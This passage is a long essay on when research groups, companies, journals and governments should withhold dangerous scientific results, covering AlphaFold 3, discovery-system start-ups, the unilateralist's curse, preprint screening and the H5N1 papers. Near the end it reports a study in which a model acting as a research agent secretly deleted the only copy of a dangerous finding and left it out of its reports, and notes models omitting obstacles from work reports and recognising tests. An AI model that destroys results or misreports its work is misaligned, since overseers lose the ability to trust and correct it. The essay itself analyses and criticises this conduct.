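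DeepMind gave business reasons for its decision, and the journal that had accepted the decision cited safety afterwards. Skipper may have had good grounds for concern, since a program that predicts how molecules interact has obvious harmful uses as well as beneficial ones. Without a safety statement from DeepMind, though, readers could not tell which part of AlphaFold 3 was supposed to be dangerous, or whether six months would make it any safer.

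### How DeepMind had handled AlphaMissense

Eight months earlier, DeepMind had given a safety reason for withholding part of a different model. AlphaMissense predicts which small changes in human proteins are likely to cause disease, and it helps doctors understand rare genetic conditions. When *Science* published it in September 2023, DeepMind released the source code but withheld the weights, which make up the trained model. DeepMind wrote in the paper that this was to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". Its responsible AI team had assessed the decision with an unnamed outside biosafety expert.

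Johnson compares this to giving someone a cake recipe but not the cake, and would have accepted the same arrangement for AlphaFold 3.

DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 but at first withheld it for AlphaFold 3. A biosecurity concern about both models would not by itself explain this difference. A commercial motive easily explains it, because Isomorphic Labs' business depended directly on AlphaFold 3.

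### The race to rebuild it

Callaway (2024), in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*, reported in June that other researchers were already trying to build fully accessible versions without waiting for DeepMind to keep its promise. They could start from the pseudocode, and most of the protein structures they needed for training were in public databases. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose group at Columbia University was among them, wanted a version that people could retrain, possibly on private data, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

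The Chinese company Baidu released its version, HelixFold3, at the end of August 2024, less than four months after the paper. The American start-up Chai Discovery followed with Chai-1 in September. Several companies had built tools based on AlphaFold 3 by the time DeepMind released its own code on 11 November, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), a summary of *Nature*'s report. Later that month researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies could use as freely as academics. AlQuraishi and his partners released a preview of their version, OpenFold3, in October 2025. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes this model, whose backers include people from drug companies.

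When DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3, anyone could download it for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and only on request, according to Human Progress' *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. On the day of the release, Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told users of a molecular graphics program that applicants had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Isomorphic Labs still says the release is for academic use.

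These conditions make some sense for safety, because DeepMind learns who has the weights. But they mainly separate academic users from commercial ones. A university virologist can get the weights within a few days, while a pharmaceutical company that wants to design heart drugs can't use the model. Such a company is much more likely to compete with Isomorphic Labs than to make weapons. The restriction also now does little to limit anyone who is content with one of the other versions.

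Isomorphic Labs has since disclosed less. In February 2026 it published a technical report on a newer drug-design system, with test results well ahead of AlphaFold 3's. The report gave too little detail for anyone to rebuild the system, and the company has not released it. Rivals who started from AlphaFold 3's pseudocode would have found it much harder to work from a report like this.

### Leap Labs, a small company with a general method

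Large laboratories can more easily publish some of their work because they have other products. A small company with a single method has more to lose. Leap Laboratories (Leap Labs) is a start-up with researchers in London that works on interpretability, the study of what a trained AI model has learned and how it reaches its answers.

When Leap Labs introduced itself in 2023, it said it wanted to slow down potentially dangerous AI systems that work across many fields and speed up narrow systems that could transform a single field. It said interpretability would help with both, by exposing the weaknesses of powerful general models and letting scientists extract new knowledge from models trained on their data.

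The company had not yet decided how open to be. It said it might make money by selling access to its software, with free or subsidised use for some researchers, or by releasing the software to everyone and charging to run it. It accepted that understanding models better might show people how to make them more capable, but thought the safety benefit would outweigh a small gain in capability. It said it was still thinking about this and wanted advice.

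In the same discussion, a reader who worried about speeding up science was not concerned about narrow systems, but thought the methods behind them might be risky. This distinction has become more important as Leap Labs has grown. In a later pitch at an AI conference, the company called its algorithms proprietary and described its technology as general purpose, suitable for any field and 100 times faster than existing methods. *The Discovery Engine* (2025), its white paper, claims the system is hundreds of times faster than manual analysis and needs only hundreds of samples. Each model the system trains is narrow because it learns from one dataset, but the method that trains and interprets these models would speed up research in many fields if it worked as well as the company claims.

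The company's own tests give some idea of whether it does. Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine*, ran the system on data from five published studies, on subjects from hepatitis C to air pollution. Its predictions were better on average in all five, though only slightly in two. In the concrete study, the typical error in predicted strength fell from 3.26 to 0.28 megapascals. The system also reported patterns that a scientist could follow up. For instance, one blood marker was associated with a lower risk of hepatitis C on its own, but with a much higher risk when a second marker was also high.

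All the paper's authors worked for Leap. Other people can compare their own models with the published scores, and a more than tenfold reduction in error on familiar data is worth checking that way. But they can't rebuild the pattern-finding stage, which the company considers its main advantage. The paper lists the kinds of model the system tries and the stages it goes through, but says only that this stage uses "novel techniques".

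Nearly anyone can use the system, however. According to Leap Laboratories' *Disco*, a guide to the current product, a new user needs only an email address. Analyses are free if the user lets the company publish the data and results. Private analyses are free up to a small monthly allowance, and paid plans start at $49 a month. A company that worried mainly about misuse would probably look most closely at the private analyses, because nobody else sees the results. Leap sells privacy as a feature, as most software companies do.

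None of this is a sign of bad faith. Neither the conference pitch nor *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Leap's 2025 essay, gives misuse as a reason for keeping the algorithms private. The essay warns instead that AI will flood science with convincing but false papers. On this evidence, Leap is protecting a trade secret in the ordinary way. The evidence does not show that it has a policy of withholding dangerous knowledge, and adopting one would hardly change what it publishes.

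### Groups that published their systems

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has openly described its discovery system, The AI Scientist, which generates research ideas, runs experiments on a computer, writes up the results as a paper and reviews it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains each stage, and Sakana has also put code for the system online. As a test, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, but the team judged none good enough for the main conference.

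Yamada and colleagues warned that such systems could overwhelm peer review, use other people's ideas without credit, or carry out dangerous experiments. They decided in advance to withdraw any accepted paper, because scientists had not yet agreed on rules for work by AI systems. They published the method but kept the outputs out of the scientific record, the reverse of what OpenAI did with its mathematical results.

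Sakana probably gave up less by publishing than Leap would have. The AI Scientist runs on other companies' language models, and the papers it writes improved as those models did. A rival with the same models could have written its own version of the surrounding software fairly soon. Several of the authors also worked at universities in Britain and Canada, where they needed to publish. Publishing also brought the company a lot of attention, which helps a start-up hire researchers.

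FutureHouse, a non-profit in San Francisco, had even less reason for secrecy because it had no shareholders. In 2025 it described a system called Robin, which proposed a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, and released the code. People carried out the laboratory experiments. Later that year FutureHouse spun off a company, Edison Scientific, to sell access to its newer research agents. This put the same group of scientists under commercial pressure, although the dangers of biology research had not suddenly increased.

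Whether a group publishes its research doesn't depend only on whether it is a non-profit or a company. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, runs a discovery tool on its own machines and gives new users 500 credits, each enough to generate and test one hypothesis. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports that researchers had used the tool to produce more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May, in subjects from cancer to cybersecurity. A group may host a tool simply because most scientists would rather not install and run it themselves.

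### Testing a stated safety reason

Since a company's silence reveals so little, outsiders have to look at how it withholds. The four questions in this table are the author's own suggestions, drawn from the cases above:

| Question | An answer that supports a safety reason | An answer that suggests a commercial one |
|---|---|---|
| Does the restriction follow the hazard? | The company withholds the dangerous parts and publishes the rest | The company withholds whatever would help competitors |
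| Can paying customers get round it? | Nobody can buy the dangerous ability | Anyone who pays can have it |
| Has an outsider reviewed it? | An independent expert has seen the withheld material and was free to object | Only the company's own staff have seen it |
| Does it expire? | It ends when a defence is ready or the danger has passed | It lasts as long as the company's lead |

AlphaMissense does fairly well on the first question, because DeepMind published the method and withheld the part that would have been easiest to misuse. AlphaFold 3 does badly, because its original website lacked an important ability that Isomorphic Labs was working on, predicting how proteins interact with potential new drugs. A restriction designed for biosecurity would have concentrated on toxins and proteins from dangerous viruses.

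It might also have distinguished among toxins. *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a summary by Rosetta Commons, a network of protein scientists, reports that simple proteins redesigned by AI tools to evade DNA screening often still worked in laboratory tests, but redesigned enzymes did not. A company that can cite such evidence has a much better argument than one that refers to safety in general.

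A company can sell access to a model and still refuse requests about nerve agents, so the question about paying customers is whether they can buy the dangerous ability. Anthropic's restrictions on biological questions applied to paying customers, including biologists with good reasons for asking, so the company presumably lost some business. A restriction that costs a company money is more convincing than one that also protects its profits, because a company that did not believe in the danger would have little reason to accept the loss.

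A company can easily say that outsiders reviewed its work, but it is hard for the public to judge that review. DeepMind consulted 50 experts about AlphaFold models, but it refused to give the code to the scientist reviewing the paper. The biosafety expert who looked at AlphaMissense remained anonymous, so nobody could ask whether the expert had seen everything or had wanted a different decision. OpenAI planned to give further details of GPT-4 to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That plan was sensible, but it couldn't reassure the public unless the public could see the advice.

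Reviewers should also examine how secrecy harms other people, because the company has little reason to do so. Rosetta Commons mentions scientists with few resources who rely on open software to study disease. An expert asked only to look for dangers will usually find some, but may recommend a narrower restriction if also asked to consider a malaria researcher who can't get the model. Outside bodies should decide who chooses these reviewers and whether a company must follow their advice.

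An expiry date limits the harm a mistake can do, but it doesn't prove that a restriction is meant for safety. DeepMind's reported six-month embargo also expires, and its purpose is to preserve a commercial lead. The condition that ends a restriction is better evidence of its motive. Microsoft's team published its work on DNA screening after companies had installed better software, so the timing depended on the danger. After a protest, DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 within six months, but didn't say that anything would become safer in that time.

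A company could answer all four questions well and still welcome the commercial advantage, or answer them badly and still be right about the danger, because a profitable secret may also be dangerous. If a firm with no outside reviewers and no expiry date says that its method would help people make viruses more contagious, the sensible response is to have someone independent test the method. It would be reckless to publish it just to show that the firm was greedy.

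## Who decides what to publish, and by what rule

In most cases so far, the group that made a discovery also decided whether to publish it. But other groups may have the same result, and each may decide separately. The result then becomes public as soon as one group decides to publish it, even if all the others judged it too dangerous.

### Why separate decisions go wrong

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

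Suppose that publishing a result would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups has the same chance *p* of wrongly concluding the opposite and publishing. If the groups decide independently, the chance that they all withhold the result is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 10 percent, that chance is 41 percent with five groups and 65 percent with ten.

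The problem in this model is that only the boldest estimate matters, even though nobody is selfish or reckless and the groups are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. Auctions have the same problem, because the highest bidder is usually someone who has overestimated what the goods are worth.

The value of *p* depends on how harmful publication would be. In Bostrom and colleagues' fuller model, each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one group in six gets a positive estimate, and with four groups the chance that at least one publishes is about even. If the true value is −3, even five groups have less than a 1 percent chance of publishing. The curse is therefore worst for moderately harmful results, the kind sensible people disagree about.

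When any one party can veto publication, the error reverses and too little gets published. Suppose that a paper would do more good than harm, and that each of five reviewers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting. If one objection stops the paper, the five will block it 41 percent of the time. Ten reviewers would block it 65 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A research group that needs permission from its university, its funder, its commercial partner and a journal is in a similar position.

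A majority vote does much better in both cases. If five reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But reviewers who have all read the same misleading safety test will tend to make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it.

People also can't vote if they don't know who else has the result, as with the physicists who kept their reactor calculations secret from each other. Talking to the others may be impossible when the result itself is the dangerous information. For such cases, Bostrom and colleagues suggest an adjustment that a group can make alone, which is to estimate what publication would be worth if every other group had decided against it, because its own decision to publish changes the outcome only in that situation.

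"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which good and bad results are equally common. A lone group should publish whenever its estimate of the value of publishing is above zero. With two groups, each should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Even in a small field, then, each group should be considerably more cautious than if it were alone. The paper recommends that the dissenter defer to the others if disagreement persists after discussion. It calls the general rule the principle of conformity.

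Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this against them. Their own examples are also ambiguous. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction, and at first told nobody. When the war began he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, a fear he later thought exaggerated. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of an important debate. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge either decision.

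The historical objection is strongest where the majority suppresses an idea because it is embarrassing or unfamiliar. It is weaker for a trained AI model or a virus sequence, because nobody can recall a file after its release, whereas a society can recover from a wrong idea. The model of publication decisions also leaves out the incentives that push academics to publish and companies to keep results private.

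### Rules that laboratories make for themselves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, works on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. He worried that a better understanding of AI could help others build more capable systems. He also wanted his researchers to be able to follow an idea without stopping to consider whether it would be safe to share.

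If results are private by default, a dangerous one stays private even if nobody has noticed the danger. This suits research whose risk comes from a general speed-up of science. But outsiders can't tell how the work is going. MIRI's supporters had little to judge its private research by until 2020, when MIRI said the research had made less progress than it had hoped.

Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety, published a policy in 2022 that sorts its projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, members of specified groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. These limits are a direct response to the unilateralist's curse, because each additional person who knows about a project could decide to tell others.

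Both policies came from small organisations that worried about speeding up AI research in general. The largest AI companies have much more elaborate safety frameworks, but the decisions they announce under those frameworks are about models. With GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI reserves the most sensitive abilities in biology and computer security for "trusted defenders".

More recently, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. It was the first model OpenAI had released to outsiders that met the threshold. OpenAI responded with stronger monitoring and security for the model. That judgment gives no guidance on whether a researcher should publish the training method that made the model so capable.

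Companies also judge their own models against thresholds that outsiders find hard to interpret. Anthropic had expert teams spend 16 hours on difficult biological and chemical problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's next biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody could tell what number would have crossed it. He disagreed with Anthropic's judgment of how much the model speeds up AI research.

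A company could extend its framework to methods fairly easily. Before approving a paper, it could ask whether a competitor using the method would probably produce a model above one of the framework's thresholds. Google DeepMind reportedly reviews its papers before release, but staff said the purpose of its embargo was strategic.

### Whether researchers should be the ones to judge

One argument for leaving the decision to researchers is that they know their own work best. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a charity that funds and builds biological AI models, made this argument at the 2025 National Academies workshop on computational biology. He thought funders could supply training and tools but would be worse than researchers at spotting a model's risks.

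Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, agreed that researchers are the experts, but said they are optimistic about their work and often unaware of the dangers. He had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined a government advisory board on biosecurity. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, also warned against making individual researchers responsible for managing restricted access. She pointed to American universities that have begun employing data curators, who help researchers decide what to share long before they submit a paper.

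The two positions are compatible if researchers supply the technical facts and somebody else makes the final judgement. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, has begun extending its reviews of dangerous biology to computational work. Jim Brase, who described this to the workshop, said the laboratory still lacked the tools and policies to decide consistently which data and models to release.

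### What journals can stop

For more than twenty years, journals have claimed the right to refuse dangerous papers. In February 2003, after the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, a group of editors and scientists published a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals. They agreed that if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its potential benefit, the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it. They set no common threshold, so each editor still had to decide what counted as too harmful.

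Editors have rarely used this power to reject a paper. The American Society for Microbiology has a committee of experts that examines worrying submissions to its journals. The committee has asked authors for changes, but as of the 2025 workshop it had never rejected a paper over safety or security. This might mean that few really dangerous papers arrive, or that editors are reluctant to reject a finished study because of a hypothetical attack.

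Imperiale told the workshop that the publication stage is "way too late in the process". The experiments are finished by then, and authors rejected by one journal can try another. The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies here. If each of ten journals has a 10 percent chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous paper, authors willing to try them all have a 65 percent chance of publishing it. They can also skip journals and put the paper online.

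Several participants therefore wanted reviews to begin when a project applies for funding. Researchers would register a plan with a risk assessment and get credit for doing so. The strictest checks would apply only to the most serious dangers, and a government advisory group would help with difficult cases. Vinson, of *Science*, also reported a suggestion that access could begin with a few people and widen as reviewers learned more.

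Brase doubted that this would work for a design tool, because a journal can leave out some details of an experiment, but a person either has the tool or doesn't. His objection is weaker for a tool that runs only on its maker's machines, where the maker can limit what each user may ask. Companies usually own such tools, and participants noted that industry researchers have little reason to use traditional journals, so journals have the least influence over the groups most likely to hold a powerful discovery system.

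### Screening 52,000 preprints

Preprint servers have to check submissions quickly. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that bioRxiv, the main server for biology, screens for dangerous material and gives worrying papers a closer look. But he said its staff need more resources and a clearer idea of what to worry about.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested whether software could do the first part of this work. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025, then applied a word filter for dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 percent.

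They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent of these papers from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned dual-use research, such as whether a virus could infect new hosts, and three concerned pandemic potential. The team defined the other five itself, and these concerned practical details such as how to make an agent. The model scored each paper three times, and the team flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

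The team flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, or 23.2 percent, but those 1,000 had already passed the word filter. If the same rate held for all 2,361 papers that passed the filter, about 550 would be flagged, or 1 percent of the whole collection. Over two years that is roughly five a week, which a small team of human experts could read.

It is much less certain whether the software picks the right five. No large group of human experts checked its choices. When a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the screened papers, its average was 0.19, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's scores also varied from one run to the next. None of the 17 criteria reached the usual reliability standard of 0.80, and the criterion for synthesis routes reached only 0.33. One flagged paper was about how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which public health officials want to know.

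Sharma and colleagues say the scores map what is openly available but don't measure whether anyone could use it. The software never read the methods, code or supplementary files, where the most useful details usually are. An author could keep a dangerous technique out of the abstract without changing the rest of the paper.

Screening of this kind would probably miss research that speeds up science in general. As a control, the team scored 500 random papers from a preprint server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, where computer scientists post many of their new AI methods. The papers averaged 0.001 out of 5. A paper on choosing experiments more efficiently would not mention a virus or its synthesis, even if the method later helped someone with both.

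### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Governments faced this question in 2011, when two groups modified the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects.

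The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the mutations and the details of the methods. The journals were willing to consider this, but *Science* wanted the government to set up a way for scientists with a real need to get the missing details.

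In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind. The halt lasted about a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together experts, many of them flu researchers, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They argued that laboratories tracking bird flu could watch for the mutations if they knew what to look for. They also thought that setting up a system to share the details with selected people would be impractical in the time available.

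The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions and new information about the experiments. Fouchier had clarified, for example, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board now voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

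Imperiale, who served on the board, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health had not followed the board's first recommendation. The board had changed its advice by the time the papers appeared. Each side can reasonably claim the outcome was right, since nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack, and the mutations gave surveillance laboratories something to look for.

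The decision process worked badly. The board first saw the work after the experiments were over and several people already knew the results. An American board, an international panel, two journals and a Dutch export office all had a say, but they had no agreed way to settle a disagreement. The compromise of publishing without the details failed largely because there was no trusted body to hold them. Thirteen years later, the Paraphrase Project had such a body in IBBIS, which is a large part of why *Science* could accept a paper with some of its data missing.

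### What American policy covers

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern while the board was reconsidering the bird flu papers. It covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. In May 2024 the White House announced a replacement that also covered pathogens that scientists make more likely to cause a pandemic. The new policy would require institutions that receive federal research money to review such work before it started and plan how to communicate the results.

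The 2024 policy did not impose the same duties on work done only on computers. It encouraged institutions to watch for models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and let them decide on any other oversight. The requirements did not apply to most companies that build discovery systems with investors' money.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. A year later, Sharma and colleagues were still using its definitions for their screening. They say existing frameworks are based on particular agents and pathogens, so a new AI-designed protein or sequence can fall outside them. They also count fewer than 25 countries with any formal oversight of dual-use research, so a group could work without it in many places.

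American policy has moved faster on the step that turns a digital design into a physical thing. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify their customers' identities. NTI reports that analysts are concerned that the bill relies on comparing orders with known sequences, the weakness that the Paraphrase Project exposed. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that the country had a national policy on screening by late November.

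These measures apply to orders and don't restrict publication. They are more useful against a general speed-up in biology than rules about papers would be, because they work regardless of which method produced the design. They don't protect against dangerous results that are themselves information, such as an attack on a cipher.

American agencies and companies have tried acting together on cryptography. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz described a joint statement on recent advances in the field from three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, and another from eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both the government and the companies urged a rapid move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz thought the situation was still too unclear to explain in full. Companies that agree on one warning avoid part of the unilateralist's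 curse, because none of them has to decide alone how much to reveal. But eight large companies can arrange a joint statement much more easily than all the people who might find the same attack.

### AI systems that hold a dangerous finding

All of these rules assume that a person learns of a result before anyone can publish it. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect research to pass along chains of people and AI agents at several institutions. An AI agent in such a chain may be the first to see a dangerous finding, and it decides what to put in its report.

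In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, published on 13 November 2026, Kezin, hronir and Chua told each model they tested that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a finding that no human could make in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. They also told it that these reports often leak to the military.

Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three ordinary ones from mathematics, biology or physics. Each field had eight main findings, five of them dual-use. One was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. No prompt called a finding dangerous or mentioned weapons, so the model had to identify the danger itself.

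GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 percent of its reports. In 57 percent of the episodes, it deleted the result and did not report it. In one of these, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read some routine files, and then reported only the ordinary findings. It sometimes reported the danger openly, and in one case it recommended treating the factoring result as the highest priority.

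Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and always reported it when they did. GPT-5.6 and Astra both come from OpenAI, so the company's values alone can't explain the difference between them. A laboratory that switched its research agents from one model to the other could change what happens to dangerous findings without anyone deciding to.

The experiment shows what the models do in one unusual situation. The warning about the military gave them a strong reason to stay silent, and they had no private way to ask a person for advice. The claim that no human could make the finding ruled out rediscovery, and the possibility of rediscovery is in practice one of the best reasons to warn people early. The findings were also invented, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6 Astra often recognises when someone is testing it. A model that suspects a test may behave differently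 in a real laboratory.

There is still a case for letting a model withhold a finding, because the model may be the only one that knows about it and the finding can still be released later. A model that puts a recipe for a pathogen into a report it expects to leak is also making a bad publication decision. Leo Szilard set an encouraging precedent. Kezin and colleagues recall that he worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and filed a secret patent the next year to keep the idea from spreading.

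Szilard's patent left a record that other people could eventually read. The main advantage of withholding a result over publishing it is that the decision can be reversed, and deleting the only copy removes that option. Deletion can also hurt defenders. If fast factoring were possible, everyone who relies on encryption would need to know as soon as possible, and a model that destroyed the proof would leave them exposed to whoever found it next.

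Secret deletion also makes it harder to trust the agent's other reports, because people can't tell an agent that hides a result for good reasons from one that hides a mistake. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, so newer models are not clearly better in this respect. Someone could also exploit a tendency to withhold. For example, a dishonest employee could get an agent to hide a finding from the rest of the company by telling it that its reports leak to the military.

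Copies of one model also tend to share its mistakes. If a hundred scientists each misjudge a harmless result as dangerous 10 percent of the time, most will still report it, whereas a hundred copies of one model may all suppress it. A majority vote among the copies would do very little to correct the mistake.

The best arrangement is probably to let a model leave dangerous details out of an insecure report, as long as it preserves the result and tells a designated person that it withheld something. Even that message could attract attention if it leaked, so it should go through a separate, better protected channel. The models in the experiment did not have one.

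### A procedure, tried on an invented method

The following procedure is the author's own and combines this section's suggestions with the earlier advice to separate the layers of a discovery and give defenders time to prepare. In this invented case, six university scientists have written a program that studies past experiments and chooses the next one. In early trials, it finds a better enzyme or battery material in about 40 experiments, while existing methods need about 300. The program contains nothing dangerous, and it might speed up almost any laboratory science.

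1. Make the rules before the results arrive. When the six apply for funding, they register the project with their university and agree that none of them will release the program alone. They write down which test results would make them withhold it.
2. Estimate who else could publish. From recent papers and conference talks, they think four other groups could build something similar. With five possible publishers, they ask whether they would still want to release the program if they knew that the other four had decided against it.
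3. Look for dangers with people from other fields. A virologist, a toxicologist and a computer security specialist choose 20 harmless problems that resemble dangerous ones. The program does well on enzymes and materials. When it tries to help a phage infect new strains of bacteria, it does no better than existing methods until the team adds a component trained on 20,000 measurements of viruses. It then works four times as fast.
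4. Separate the parts. The general method and its code can be released without the virus component and the measurements behind it.
5. Let a mixed panel vote. The panel has two of the inventors, the virologist, an expert in DNA screening, and a malaria researcher who would like to use the program. Nobody has a veto. They vote 4 to 1 to publish the general method and code, and 5 to 0 to withhold the virus component and its data.
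6. Give the withheld part to someone else, with a date. An outside body like IBBIS decides who may use it. DNA companies get early access so that they can test their screening. The panel meets again in a year, or sooner if another group publishes the same thing.
7. Limit what AI agents may decide. The agents that run the tests can stop and alert a named person, but they can neither publish a result nor delete it. Every result goes into a protected record before an agent writes its report.

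The panel had an easy decision because the danger was concentrated in one component. If the general method had sped up the phage work by itself, the panel would have had to choose between publishing a faster way to make better phages, which could cure infections or teach someone how to adapt other viruses, and withholding the method from thousands of scientists who don't work with viruses. It could have let approved laboratories use the program on the university's machines for a year while the virologist tested it further. If the other four groups were close behind, it might have decided that even a year of restricted access was too long to justify.

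A company could follow the same steps, but it would have to let people it had not chosen onto the panel and accept the result if it lost the vote. If it still wanted to withhold part of the method that the panel had cleared for publication, it would need to give a separate reason, such as that the part was a trade secret.

The procedure depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If five independent reviewers are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If each is wrong 40 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than one reviewer alone. Nobody knows which error rate is closer for reviewers judging a general discovery method. Panels could begin to find out by recording their predictions, including how soon others will reach the result and what they will use it for, and checking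 them on the review date.
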